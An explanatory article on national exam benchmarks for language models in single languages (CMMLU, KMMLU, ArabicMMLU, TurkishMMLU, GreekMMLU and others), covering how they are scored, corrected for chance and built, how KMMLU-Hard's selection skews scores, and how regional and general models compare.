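# National exam benchmarks for language models in single languages (CMMLU, KMMLU, ArabicMMLU, TurkishMMLU and others): what they show and where they stop

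## What these exam benchmarks are and how they are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers test many systems and compare the scores. One of the best known for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented its 15,908 English questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history and law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options and one right answer, so random guessing scores about 25%, the chance level. Most models in 2020 scored close to that, but the largest version of GPT-3 reached 43.9%.

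Since 2023, researchers in many countries have built tests of the same form from their own school, university and licensing exams. These tests are called native exam benchmarks because their questions were originally written in the target language for examinees in that country. CMMLU, for Mandarin Chinese, was among the earliest. Others include ArabicMMLU (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024), KMMLU for Korean (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024), TurkishMMLU (Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) and the more recent GreekMMLU (Zhang, Konomi and colleagues, 2026).

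| Benchmark | Language | Subjects or tasks | Questions | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English | 57 | 15,908 | 4 | 25% |
| CMMLU | Mandarin Chinese | 67 | 11,528 | 4 | 25% |
| KMMLU (test set) | Korean | 45 | 35,030 | 4 | 25% |
| ArabicMMLU | Modern Standard Arabic | 40 | 14,575 | 2–5 | 29% |
| TurkishMMLU | Turkish | 9 | 10,032 | 5 | 20% |
| GreekMMLU | Greek | 45 | 21,805 | 2–4 | above 25% |

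One GreekMMLU question is which deities Greek mythology associates with arts and letters. The options are the Nymphs, the Charites, the Erinyes and the Muses, and most educated readers anywhere will pick the Muses. A history question in TurkishMMLU is harder for an outsider. The examinee must pick which issue Turkish foreign policy did not have to settle after 1923, from a list of the Turkish Straits, the capitulations, foreign debts, the border with Iraq and the population exchange. The answer appears to be the capitulations, which were legal and trading privileges for foreigners in the Ottoman Empire, because the Treaty of Lausanne abolished them in 1923. Yüksel and colleagues tried the question on four leading models of the time and got three different answers.

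The Turkish example is a locally specific question, meaning that its answer depends on a single country's law, history, culture, geography or language. This category is loose enough to include questions that are easy for a foreigner, or for a model that learned mostly from English text. For example, Zhang and colleagues count mythology, including the Muses, among their Greek-specific subjects.

### Why the builders did not simply translate MMLU

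Developers often translated an existing benchmark, which was easier than writing a new one. Koto and colleagues report that the developers of Jais and AceGPT tested general knowledge on an Arabic translation of MMLU. Both are regional models, meaning models trained or further trained mainly for one language or region, in this case Arabic. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same way. GPT-4 is a general multilingual model, which covers many languages without special focus on the one being tested.

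Son and colleagues explain why translating MMLU into Korean is not enough. Machine translation leaves unnatural phrasing, typos and grammatical mistakes, and the content remains American. MMLU's high-school government and politics subject assumes familiarity with the US system, and its miscellaneous subject assumes knowledge of American slang. Better translation could fix the language errors but not the American content. For example, one question, which depends on American tort law, asks whether a salesman can recover damages after he ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives towards a house and sets off an explosive charge under the driveway.

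Zhang and colleagues add that translation can change how hard a question is, and that a score on a translated test mixes understanding of Greek with knowledge carried over from English. The second point seems a weaker argument for native tests in particular, since a model can also use what it learned in English to answer a physics question from a Greek exam.

Unlike native benchmarks, those translated from another language by people or machines provide parallel questions, meaning the same questions in two or more languages.

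### Reading off an answer

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Testers have three main ways to score this output on a multiple-choice question.

To score MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:" and counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D was most probable as the next token as the model's choice. This method is quick and always yields an answer, but it ignores every other token the model might produce. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used ranking of models, gives an example in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* of a model whose most probable next word was "Zygote". The model would not have given a letter if it had written freely, but it earned the point because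 the correct letter was the most probable of the four.

Many companies that sell access to their models do not provide the probabilities needed to compare letters. A Stanford evaluation project, described in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024), therefore switched to having the model write a reply, from which a program extracts the letter. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until the testers added an instruction to give a single letter. Scores also depend on how the program handles unclear replies. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) compares a strict program, which marks any unclear reply wrong, with an older one that fell back on choosing the option most similar in meaning. On a trial set of 100 questions, the older program scored 22 models between 2 and 13 points higher, partly because the fallback could turn a wrong letter into the right option.

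The remaining method works with the text of the options. Testers append each option to the question and compute its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds the wording. For an option of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens ),

where each probability is conditional on the question and the tokens before it. The option with the lowest perplexity wins. Dividing by T keeps long options from losing merely because they are long. An option of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a total probability of 0.1 and a perplexity of about 3.2. A one-token option with probability 0.2 is more probable as a whole, but its perplexity is 5, so the longer option wins. Some programs skip the division and compare the total probabilities instead.

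Scores depend heavily on the scoring method. Hugging Face ran the same MMLU questions through three evaluation programs. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters, 63.7% when the model had to write the letter, and 48.8% when the program compared the probabilities of full answers. Falcon-40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so LLaMA led by about seven points on letters but trailed by four on full answers. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that changing the order of the options or the method of selecting answers could shift a model by up to eight places in a ranking.

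Several of the native benchmarks mix scoring methods. Yüksel and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared answer probabilities for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and extracted answers from text for closed ones. A gap of a few points between an open and a closed model in their results may partly reflect this difference in scoring. Son and colleagues had every model write its answer. Qwen-7B scored 18.5% on KMMLU, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, most likely because it often wrote something other than an option letter. If so, the score is a poor measure of its knowledge of Korean subjects.

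Benchmarks also differ in the alphabet they use to label answer options. Arabic exams sometimes use Arabic letters, so Koto and colleagues tried prompts in Arabic and English with Arabic and Latin letters. English prompts with Latin letters gave the best results across the open models, and the team used them from then on, keeping the questions in Arabic. Zhang and colleagues used Greek throughout, including for the labels Α, Β, Γ and Δ.

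### Prompts and averages

In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only an instruction and the question. In few-shot testing, it also contains a few solved examples, usually five from the same subject, which show the model the expected answer format. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot. But on ArabicMMLU, Koto and colleagues found that few-shot examples raised scores by 2 to 10 points only for base models, which are trained just to continue text, and lowered scores for models further trained to follow instructions.

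Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. For TurkishMMLU, Yüksel and colleagues wrote step-by-step solutions to five questions per subject as examples for the model. Each solution ends with a fixed Turkish sentence that names the correct letter, so that the model would end its solutions the same way and a program could find its answer. On a hard subset of KMMLU, Son and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, from 17.1% to 27.1% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 30.5% to 25.3%.

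Those models date from early 2024. With current models, testers can no longer fully control whether the model reasons. Bayram set OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to low reasoning and asked it for one letter with no explanation, but OpenAI's interface still reported reasoning on 46% of the 12,000 questions.

Scores obtained with different prompts are therefore hard to compare. Mai and Liang cite Google's Gemini Ultra, which scored 90.0% on MMLU with an elaborate form of chain-of-thought prompting and 83.7% with ordinary five-shot prompting. Google had compared the higher figure with GPT-4's five-shot score. When Mai and Liang retested about two dozen models under nearly uniform conditions, their results differed from the developers' by up to five points.

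Finally, benchmarks differ in how they average scores. A micro average is the share of all questions answered correctly. A macro average is the mean of the accuracies in each subject, so a small subject counts as much as a large one. TurkishMMLU has 1,479 test questions in geography and 513 in religion and ethics. A model that scored 90% in geography and 50% in religion and ethics would have a macro average of 70% over the two subjects and a micro average of 79.7%. ArabicMMLU reports micro averages as its headline scores, while KMMLU and TurkishMMLU report macro averages. A macro average also depends on how the questions are grouped. GPT-4o's 83.1% on TurkishMMLU is the mean of nine subjects, whereas the mean of the four subject groups would be 77.9%.

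### Correcting for chance

The same raw score means different things on tests with different numbers of options. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share c of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With k options, its expected accuracy is p = c + (1 − c)/k. Solving for c gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

After correction for chance, a score of 60% on questions with four options becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 46.7%. With TurkishMMLU's five options, it becomes 50%. The number of options varies in ArabicMMLU, so the calculation uses the average chance level of 29%, and 60% becomes 43.7%. Random guessing always comes out at zero, and Qwen-7B's Korean score, which is below chance, comes out at about −9%.

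The formula oversimplifies how models guess. A model that can rule out two wrong options out of four has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, rather than 25%, without knowing the answer. Some models also favour certain answer positions. In Bayram's tests, the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3.5 4B, ranged from 17% to 56% depending on where the right answer appeared among ten options.

Correcting for chance also cannot fix bad answer options. Bayram took Turkish questions with five options and added five more to each, borrowed from other questions. On the 981 questions in both versions, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. After correcting for chance, it fell from 92.1% to 81.2%, so fewer lucky guesses do not explain the drop. The model missed 115 questions that it had previously answered correctly, and in 102 of them it chose a borrowed option. Some of those options were arguably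 also correct. Bayram therefore treats the corrected score as a reference value and does not claim that it measures knowledge.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its builders might have used. If the questions are independent of one another, a score of p on n questions has a standard error of

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n )

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. The Estonian part of INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions in many languages, has 224 questions and is one of the native sets in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026). At 70% accuracy its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/224), or 3.1 points, which gives an interval of plus or minus 6 points. With KMMLU's 35,030 questions the interval shrinks to about half a point.

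Correcting for chance widens these intervals because the formula divides by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of answer options. With four options, 6 points become 8. Scores for single subjects are also much less certain than the total. With 100 test questions, the minimum per subject in MMLU, a score of 70% is uncertain by plus or minus 9 points. Yüksel and colleagues tested closed models on only 900 of their questions because a single chain-of-thought run of Claude 3 Opus on the full set would have cost over $750. With 900 questions, the interval at 70% is plus or minus about 3 points.

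These intervals don't account for wrong answer keys or the effects of prompt and scoring method. A test as large as KMMLU has a half-point interval, but some developers' MMLU scores differed from Mai and Liang's by five points, and two ways of scoring LLaMA-65B gave results fifteen points apart.

Two scores near 70%, each from a separate sample of 224 questions, would have to differ by about 8.5 points for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling error. If both scores come from the same questions, the comparison can be more precise, because only the questions with different outcomes count. In Bayram's paired test, GPT-6 Astra went from right to wrong on 115 questions and from wrong to right on 11, a fall of 10.6 points with an interval of plus or minus 2.1. Treating the scores as two unrelated samples would have given plus or minus 2.8. Results from two models tested on KMMLU can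 be paired in this way, but results from a Korean exam and a Turkish exam cannot, because the exams have no questions in common.

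## How the questions are collected and selected

Korean and Turkish questions are also collected in very different ways. Native exam benchmarks take almost all their questions from existing exams. Their builders find the exams, extract and clean the text, label each question by subject and level, and decide which questions to keep. These decisions affect how hard the test is, and some lower one model's score more than another's.

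The table below includes three benchmarks not yet mentioned. *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (Koto, Aisyah and colleagues, 2023) introduced IndoMMLU, which covers Indonesian and nine of the country's local languages and cultures. *SinhalaMMLU* (Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from Sri Lanka's national curriculum to test models in Sinhala, which over 17 million people there speak. *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of Kyrgyz tests that includes KyrgyzMMLU.

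| Benchmark | Questions | Subjects | Main source | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | 11,528 | 67 | Mostly scanned PDFs, including mock exams | Elementary school to professional |
| KMMLU | 371,002 collected, 243,777 kept, 35,030 in the test | 45 | Exam websites, mostly licensing tests | High school to professional |
| ArabicMMLU | 14,575 | 40 | Exams from eight countries | Primary school to university, plus driving tests and others |
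| IndoMMLU | 14,981 | 64 | Exam questions on public websites | Primary school to university entrance |
| TurkishMMLU | 10,032 | 9 | Education ministry's practice platform | Grades 9–12 |
| GreekMMLU | 21,805 | 45 | Openly licensed school, professional and government exams | Primary school to professional |
| SinhalaMMLU | 7,044 | 30 | Education ministry's e-learning platform and past papers | Grades 6–13 |
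| KyrgyzMMLU | 7,977 | 9 | National university admission test | School subjects of grades 6–11, plus medicine |

### Finding exams

Some teams pay people to find questions. For IndoMMLU, seven teachers, chosen from 70 applicants, gathered questions with answer keys from public websites. Each worked about five full days and collected an average of over 400 questions a day. At that pace they could hardly have solved the questions they copied, so the accuracy of the answer keys depends mostly on the websites they came from.

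Koto and colleagues gave ten native speakers two months to collect questions for ArabicMMLU, with a quota of 1,000 to 2,000 each, and told them to skip any question without an answer key. What the workers could find online affected how many questions came from each country. Jordan provides 6,053 of the questions and Saudi Arabia only 104, although two of the ten workers came from Saudi Arabia.

CMMLU's builders hired four people at 50 yuan an hour to collect questions, which took about 250 hours. If those were paid hours, the labour cost about 12,500 yuan, or less than $2,000. The four looked for questions that were hard to find on the open web, such as those from mock exams and quiz shows. More than ten of CMMLU's subjects, including Chinese food culture, do not usually appear in standard exams.

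KMMLU is much larger because Son and colleagues used a program to crawl exam websites, which collected questions from 533 exams held between 1999 and 2023. After cleaning, 243,777 questions remained, of which 235,976 (97%) came from occupational licensing tests. The rest came from a civil service aptitude test and the university entrance exam.

Other teams got their questions from education ministries. Yüksel and colleagues took the TurkishMMLU questions, which were written by curriculum experts, from a ministry website where high-school students practise for the university entrance exam. Pramodya and colleagues relied mainly on a similar platform in Sri Lanka. Turatali and colleagues got theirs officially from a department under Kyrgyzstan's education ministry. Those questions come from a national test that has controlled university admission since 2002. Its designers chose to test reasoning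 as well as school knowledge because rural schools often lack qualified teachers. In one question, test-takers work out what Askar must pay to send 600 soms if the post office charges 10%.

When questions come from an official source, the answer key is more likely to be correct, but the benchmark is also limited to one ministry's curriculum and, for TurkishMMLU, to four years of high school.

### Turning pages into questions

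Many exams exist only as PDFs, often scans, so the builders need optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text. Over 80% of CMMLU and over 65% of SinhalaMMLU came from PDFs this way. CMMLU's builders preferred PDFs because they thought the text was less likely to be in language models' training data, and Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for GreekMMLU. The advantage probably shrinks once a team publishes its questions, since the published files are much easier to copy than the scans were.

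OCR makes mistakes, especially with formulas and less common alphabets. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku to repair damaged Greek text and mathematical notation, with instructions to keep the original meaning and write no new questions. This saves a lot of work, but a model replaces garbled text with likely wording, which may differ from the original exam. Five native speakers with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions and answers, including every one of the about 4,400 questions from unofficial sources.

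Extracting questions from websites also causes formatting problems. Yüksel and colleagues read random batches of 30 questions, corrected their extraction program whenever they found a fault, and stopped after several batches in a row had none.

Builders also drop questions that don't suit a text-only test. ArabicMMLU, IndoMMLU, TurkishMMLU and SinhalaMMLU all exclude questions with images, and ArabicMMLU also excludes those with tables. This probably removes much of what geography and physics exams ask about maps, graphs and circuits, so a geography score covers only the part of the subject that can be tested in text.

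IndoMMLU and SinhalaMMLU leave out mathematics. IndoMMLU argues that mathematics questions contain little language and that other tests already cover the subject. SinhalaMMLU adds that Sri Lankan mathematics exams are not usually multiple-choice. Leaving out mathematics can noticeably raise a model's average. Mathematics was GPT-4o's worst subject on TurkishMMLU, at 59% without chain-of-thought prompting, and excluding it would have raised the model's average from 83.1% to 86.1%.

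### Cleaning and removing duplicates

Son and colleagues removed about 127,000 questions, 34% of those they had crawled. They used trained classifiers, text patterns and lists of suspicious words to find broken questions, and accepted that these filters would also discard some good ones. Many of the other deleted questions were duplicates, because Korean licensing exams repeat questions from one season to the next.

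Duplicates distort a score because a model that answers a repeated question correctly earns the point more than once. They also make the calculated margin of error too narrow, because the formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. If every question in a set of 1,000 appeared twice, the true margin of error would be that of 500 questions, about 1.4 times as wide.

Exact copies are easy to find by program, but rewordings are harder. For SinhalaMMLU, Pramodya and colleagues used cosine similarity. A program represents each question as a list of numbers, or vector, and compares two vectors u and v by

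cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The team removed questions whose similarity exceeded 0.95. Any such threshold makes mistakes. "Which of these is a mammal?" and "Which of these is not a mammal?" share almost all their words but have different answers, while two differently worded questions can test the same fact.

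KMMLU's cleaning seems to have left some repetition. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro*, found overlap between KMMLU's training and test questions. This was part of why they built two newer Korean tests, one of them from national professional licensing exams.

Teams also treat the number of answer options differently. ArabicMMLU and GreekMMLU keep the number each exam had. Son and colleagues deleted questions with fewer than four options and adjusted those with more than four. Cutting a question from five options to four raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%, and the question becomes easier still if the deleted option was one that fooled people. Pramodya and colleagues instead used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a fourth option for each of 44 geography questions that had three. They did not test that model, so no model answered questions it had helped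 to write.

### Labelling subject and level

Most benchmark builders take their subject categories from the source exams. KMMLU's subjects therefore include gas technology and refrigerating machinery, while TurkishMMLU has nine high-school subjects. Zhang and colleagues had more varied material and drew up their own list of 45 subjects, eight of them specific to Greece.

Benchmarks often use subject labels to classify questions as local. CMMLU marks 16 whole subjects as specific to China. Son and colleagues instead chose individual questions from KMMLU for a subset on Korean knowledge. A keyword search found 2,149 candidates, and two authors read these and kept 1,305. Labelling by subject takes less work but lets in questions that aren't local, like the one about the Muses.

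These benchmarks usually label a question's level by school grade. ArabicMMLU has 3,239 primary-school questions, 1,775 from middle school, 4,963 from high school and 892 from university. Another 3,706, including the driving-test questions, have no level. About half of GreekMMLU's public questions come from professional exams.

Pramodya and colleagues used grade as a measure of difficulty, labelling questions from grades 6–8 easy, 9–11 medium and 12–13 hard. Most of the hard questions have five options and the medium ones four, so a model that guessed at random would score about five percentage points lower on the hard set than on the medium set.

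TurkishMMLU gives reason to doubt that a question's school grade indicates how hard it is for models. The ministry's platform shows what percentage of its users answered each question correctly, and Yüksel and colleagues used these percentages to sort the questions by difficulty. The easy ones are the 30% with the highest success rates, above about 41%, and the hard ones are the 30% with the lowest, below about 28%. The question about Turkish foreign policy after 1923 had a success rate of 40%, which makes it medium. All 16 models they examined did worse on questions with lower success rates, but none did significantly worse on questions from higher grades. A hard question from grade 9 was apparently about as hard for the models as a hard one from grade 12.

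### How KMMLU's test set was chosen

KMMLU shows how much the selection of questions can matter. After cleaning, its builders had 243,777 questions, the subject of each, and the success rates of real examinees for about 90% of the exams. They put the questions with the lowest success rates into the test set, with at least 100 per subject. This set contains 35,030 questions, or 14% of the total. Another 225 became solved examples for few-shot prompts, and the other 208,522 became training data that developers may use.

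About 70% of KMMLU's cleaned questions come from exams that require at least two years of work experience. Nearly 99,000 questions come from exams that require at least four years, and about 7,000 from exams that require at least nine. KMMLU therefore mostly tests what people learn in an occupation, and its test set concentrates on questions that candidates in those occupations got wrong. Most of the licences use a pass mark of 80%, but that mark applies to a whole exam, not to this selection of questions.

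Yüksel and colleagues did no such filtering for TurkishMMLU. They kept both easy and hard questions, on material that teenagers use to practise for one exam.

TurkishMMLU's results by difficulty give an idea of how a filter like KMMLU's would have changed its scores. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o scored 88.2% on a 900-question sample and 80.1% on the hard questions in it, while Llama-3 70B scored 63.3% and 43.2%. Using only the hard questions would have lowered GPT-4o's score by 8 points and Llama's by 20, widening the gap between the same two models from 25 points to 37.

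It is less clear how much the filter lowered scores on KMMLU itself. Son and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with that of human examinees and saw no clear relationship. Korean professionals and language models may find different things difficult, but a relationship would also be harder to see because the test set was selected for low success rates and contains few questions that people found easy.

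Success rates also measure a question's difficulty imperfectly, because they depend on who takes the exam. A simple question in an exam open to anyone can have a lower success rate than a difficult one in an exam for engineers with nine years of experience. Son and colleagues acknowledge that some groups of candidates were more professional than others. Collecting their own data from a single group would have solved the problem, but they could not afford it.

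Selecting questions with low success rates can also pick out bad questions, because people fail questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. If 2% of the cleaned Korean questions were faulty in this way, and all of them ended up in the 14% that Son and colleagues selected, about one test question in seven would be faulty. This is a worst case, but it shows why a test made of the hardest questions needs more checking than a random sample from the same exams.

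### KMMLU-Hard and the models that shaped it

Running a model on all 35,030 questions is expensive, so Son and colleagues also released a smaller set, KMMLU-Hard. They describe it as 4,104 questions that at least one of four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, HyperCLOVA X and GPT-4) got wrong. It has 23 to 100 questions per subject.

A rule like this lowers the scores of the four models in particular. Suppose models A and B each miss 40 questions on a test of 100, with 20 of the misses in common. The hard set is then the 60 questions that at least one of them missed. A and B each got 20 of these right, so their scores fall from 60% on the full test to 33% on the hard set. A third model, C, also misses 40 of the 100 questions, but its mistakes are unrelated to those of A and B. About 24 of its mistakes should fall in the hard set, so it still scores about 60% there, almost twice as high as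 A and B, even though all three models have the same score on the full test.

In general, if a selecting model gets a share e of the full test wrong and the hard questions make up a share h of that test, its accuracy on them is

1 − e/h.

The rule removes only questions that the model answered correctly, so all its errors remain in the hard set. For model A, e is 0.4 and h is 0.6, so the formula gives 33%. The formula also holds on average when builders use a random sample of the hard questions.

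Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the scores of outside models fall too. KMMLU's results without chain-of-thought prompting show both effects:

| Model | Used to select the hard questions? | Full test | KMMLU-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | Yes | 53.4% | 17.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 42.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | No | 47.3% | 22.6% |

HyperCLOVA X leads Qwen-72B-Chat by six points on the full test but trails it by more than five on the hard one. From the hard test alone, a reader would conclude that the Chinese model is better at Korean professional subjects than the Korean one. The way the hard questions were selected does not fully explain this reversal. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also used to select them, yet its score fell by about half, roughly the same proportion as Qwen-72B-Chat's.

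Scores below the 25% chance level, such as HyperCLOVA X's, are another sign of the selection. The hard set contains many questions on which HyperCLOVA X had already chosen a wrong option, and a model tested again in the same way will mostly choose the same one.

This also casts some doubt on HyperCLOVA X's ten-point gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Almost any change in how a model answers will correct some of its known mistakes, even if the new method is no better. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's score barely changed, so part of HyperCLOVA X's gain may be real. A test on randomly chosen questions would have shown whether it was.

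The rule as published also seems incomplete. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 40% in education, a subject with at least 100 test questions, so it must have missed at least 60, all of which should qualify as hard. But the models' scores on the hard education questions, such as 17.4% and 26.1%, correspond to 4 and 6 right answers out of 23. If education has only 23 hard questions, Son and colleagues must have applied a stricter condition.

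Yüksel and colleagues also cut costs by using a random sample of 100 questions per subject, spread evenly over the grades. The scores of 32 open models on this sample and on the full TurkishMMLU had a correlation of 0.999. A random sample can therefore replace the full test, whereas KMMLU-Hard is a different test with its own ranking. For commercial models, Turatali and colleagues also used random samples of up to 100 questions per subject.

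### Copyright and release

Researchers may find a question without having the right to publish it. Son and colleagues removed questions from exams with restrictive licences, most of them medical or financial, and questions that quoted Korean literature still under copyright. They checked the test set by hand and replaced 147 questions. The training set was too large to check this way, so they deleted questions from sources that the manual check had identified as private, and used copyright notices on the crawled web pages to find others.

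KMMLU's selection of questions left gaps in Korean language, medicine and finance, according to its paper. Its 45 subjects include Korean history but neither Korean language nor Korean literature. TurkishMMLU has 1,041 test questions on Turkish language and literature, and 21% of IndoMMLU is about the Indonesian language. A high KMMLU score therefore shows that a model can answer technical and legal questions written in Korean, but it is weaker evidence about the model's grasp of Korean grammar or poetry.

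Zhang and colleagues collected questions only from sources whose licences or terms allow reuse, so they did not have to remove any later. This excluded exams whose owners do not allow reuse from the start.

Son and colleagues put KMMLU online for six months and invited corrections before they finalised it. They received five reports and changed 741 questions as a result. The licence of the final version allows people to copy it but not to distribute altered versions. Read strictly, this means other researchers would need permission to publish a corrected KMMLU, or a translated one for tests with parallel questions.

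Publishing a benchmark's questions lets anyone repeat the test, but it also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues published 16,857 GreekMMLU questions and withheld another 4,948, about 23% of each subject, for a private ranking.

### Who builds and pays for the tests

Universities built most of these benchmarks, usually with small budgets. Researchers in Munich and Cambridge made TurkishMMLU with funding from the German research foundation (DFG), and researchers in Japan and Sri Lanka made SinhalaMMLU. MBZUAI, an artificial intelligence university in Abu Dhabi, contributed to the Indonesian, Arabic and Greek tests. Fajri Koto, Haonan Li and Timothy Baldwin all worked on CMMLU, IndoMMLU and ArabicMMLU, which helps explain why the three benchmarks are so alike.

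Some benchmark builders also make models that they test. Four of KMMLU's nine authors worked at NAVER Cloud, part of the company behind HyperCLOVA X, and three at EleutherAI, the research group that made the Polyglot-Ko Korean models. ArabicMMLU's authors include Neha Sengupta of the technology company Core42, who was also first author of the Jais paper. A version of Jais scored highest among the open models on ArabicMMLU.

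None of this shows that anyone designed a test to favor a model. GPT-4 beat the home model in both cases, and Polyglot-Ko scored only a little above chance on KMMLU. Small decisions that happen to suit a familiar model are a more plausible worry. One example is how the solved examples for KMMLU's chain-of-thought prompts were written. Son and colleagues could not pay experts in 45 fields, so they had GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X draft 40 solutions to each example question, then picked one and corrected it where necessary. HyperCLOVA X was therefore prompted with examples that it may have helped to write. Of the four models tested, only HyperCLOVA X improved in every group of subjects with these prompts.

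## Observed scores: regional models against general multilingual models

NAVER, which makes HyperCLOVA X, and similar developers in other countries expect a model with a lot of local-language training to serve local users better than a general multilingual one. Overall exam scores give a first indication of whether they are right. But researchers score finished models, which differ in size, training data, age and tuning all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a higher score.

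### Scores from 2023 and 2024

The table gives early results on four native exam benchmarks. The number in a model's name is usually its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Benchmark | Best closed general model | Best regional model | Best open general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | GPT-4, 70.95% | Baichuan2-13B, 61.32% | LLaMA2-70B, 53.21% |
| KMMLU | GPT-4, 59.95% | HyperCLOVA X, 53.40% | Qwen-72B, 50.83% |
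| ArabicMMLU | GPT-4, 72.5% | Jais-chat 30B, 62.3% | BLOOMZ 7B, 47.8% |
| TurkishMMLU | GPT-4o, 83.1% | Trendyol-LLM 7B chat, 38.0% | Llama-3 70B, 67.3% |

A closed general model came first on all four tests. On the Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, the best regional model still beat OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 or the ChatGPT of early 2023. ChatGPT scored 55.51% on CMMLU, about six points below the score *BaichuanSEED* (2024) reports for the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B. Jais-chat beat GPT-3.5 by 4.6 points on the Arabic test, and HyperCLOVA X beat it by 11 points on the Korean test.

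Baichuan2 also beat LLaMA2-70B, a model more than five times its size. The CMMLU paper attributes this to the quality of Baichuan2's training data and concludes that good data in one or two languages can make up for a smaller model. But Baichuan2 had also learned a good deal from English, since it scored 59.83% on the English MMLU in the same *BaichuanSEED* comparison.

The online retailer Trendyol made a regional model, Trendyol-LLM 7B, by training Meta's Llama-2 further on Turkish. It scored 29 points below Llama-3 70B in Turkish. But Llama-3 70B is ten times as large and a generation newer, so the gap does not show that Turkish training was useless.

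Tuning also complicates the comparison. On ArabicMMLU, the base version of Jais 13B scored 32.2%, barely above chance, while the version its developers tuned to follow instructions scored 54.8%. BLOOMZ 7B, a tuned general model, beats the base version by 16 points but loses to the tuned version by 7. These are zero-shot results, which tend to understate what base models know.

In Korean, tuning sometimes lowered the score. The chat versions of Qwen-72B and LLaMA2-70B scored 3.6 and 5.8 points below their base versions on KMMLU. Son and colleagues suspect that the base models had learned Korean from text that their developers' filters had missed, and that the more carefully chosen tuning data contained no Korean.

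### Training compute and transfer in Korean

EleutherAI trained Polyglot-Ko only on Korean text, yet its largest version, with 12.8 billion parameters, scored just 29.26% on KMMLU, about four points above chance. Son and colleagues attribute the weak result mainly to a small training budget. They estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Applying the formula to three of their models gives a striking comparison:

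| Model | Training tokens | Of which Korean | Operations | KMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot-Ko-12.8B | about 167 billion | all | 1.3 × 10²² | 29.26% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2 trillion | about 1.2 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 31.26% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 2 trillion | about 1.2 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 40.28% |

Only 0.06% of LLaMA2's training text was Korean. LLaMA2-70B therefore saw about 140 times less Korean than Polyglot-Ko, but it used about 65 times as much training computation and scored 11 points higher.

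The likely explanation is transfer between languages. A model can learn how a refrigeration cycle works from English text and use that knowledge in a Korean exam if it knows enough Korean to understand the question. Many KMMLU questions allow this, since Son and colleagues judged that only about a fifth of a sample of them needed specifically Korean knowledge.

The KMMLU paper also presents the result as evidence against the "curse of multilinguality", the idea that adding languages to a model makes it worse at each of them. Earlier studies had found that BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages, did worse in English than English-only models. The Korean comparison seems too uneven to settle this. A fair test would compare a Korean-only model and a multilingual one of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation, but LLaMA2-70B had far more of both than Polyglot-Ko. LLaMA2-13B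 is close to Polyglot-Ko in size, but it had 12 times the computation and scored only two points higher, with both models not far above chance. The scores do support the conclusion that a developer with a small budget gains little by training a Korean model from scratch.

### The same model before and after local training

Developers can instead continue training a general model on text in the target language. This gives a much better comparison, because the models before and after have the same size and the same original training. All the models below are base versions.

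| General model | Regional version | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Llama-2-Ko-7B | KMMLU | 25.00% | 30.10% | 5.1 |
| Yi-6B | Yi-Ko-6B | KMMLU | 34.70% | 40.55% | 5.9 |
| Yi-34B | Yi-Ko-34B | KMMLU | 43.90% | 50.46% | 6.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B | AceGPT-7B | ArabicMMLU | 33.4% | 36.3% | 2.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | AceGPT-13B | ArabicMMLU | 36.1% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
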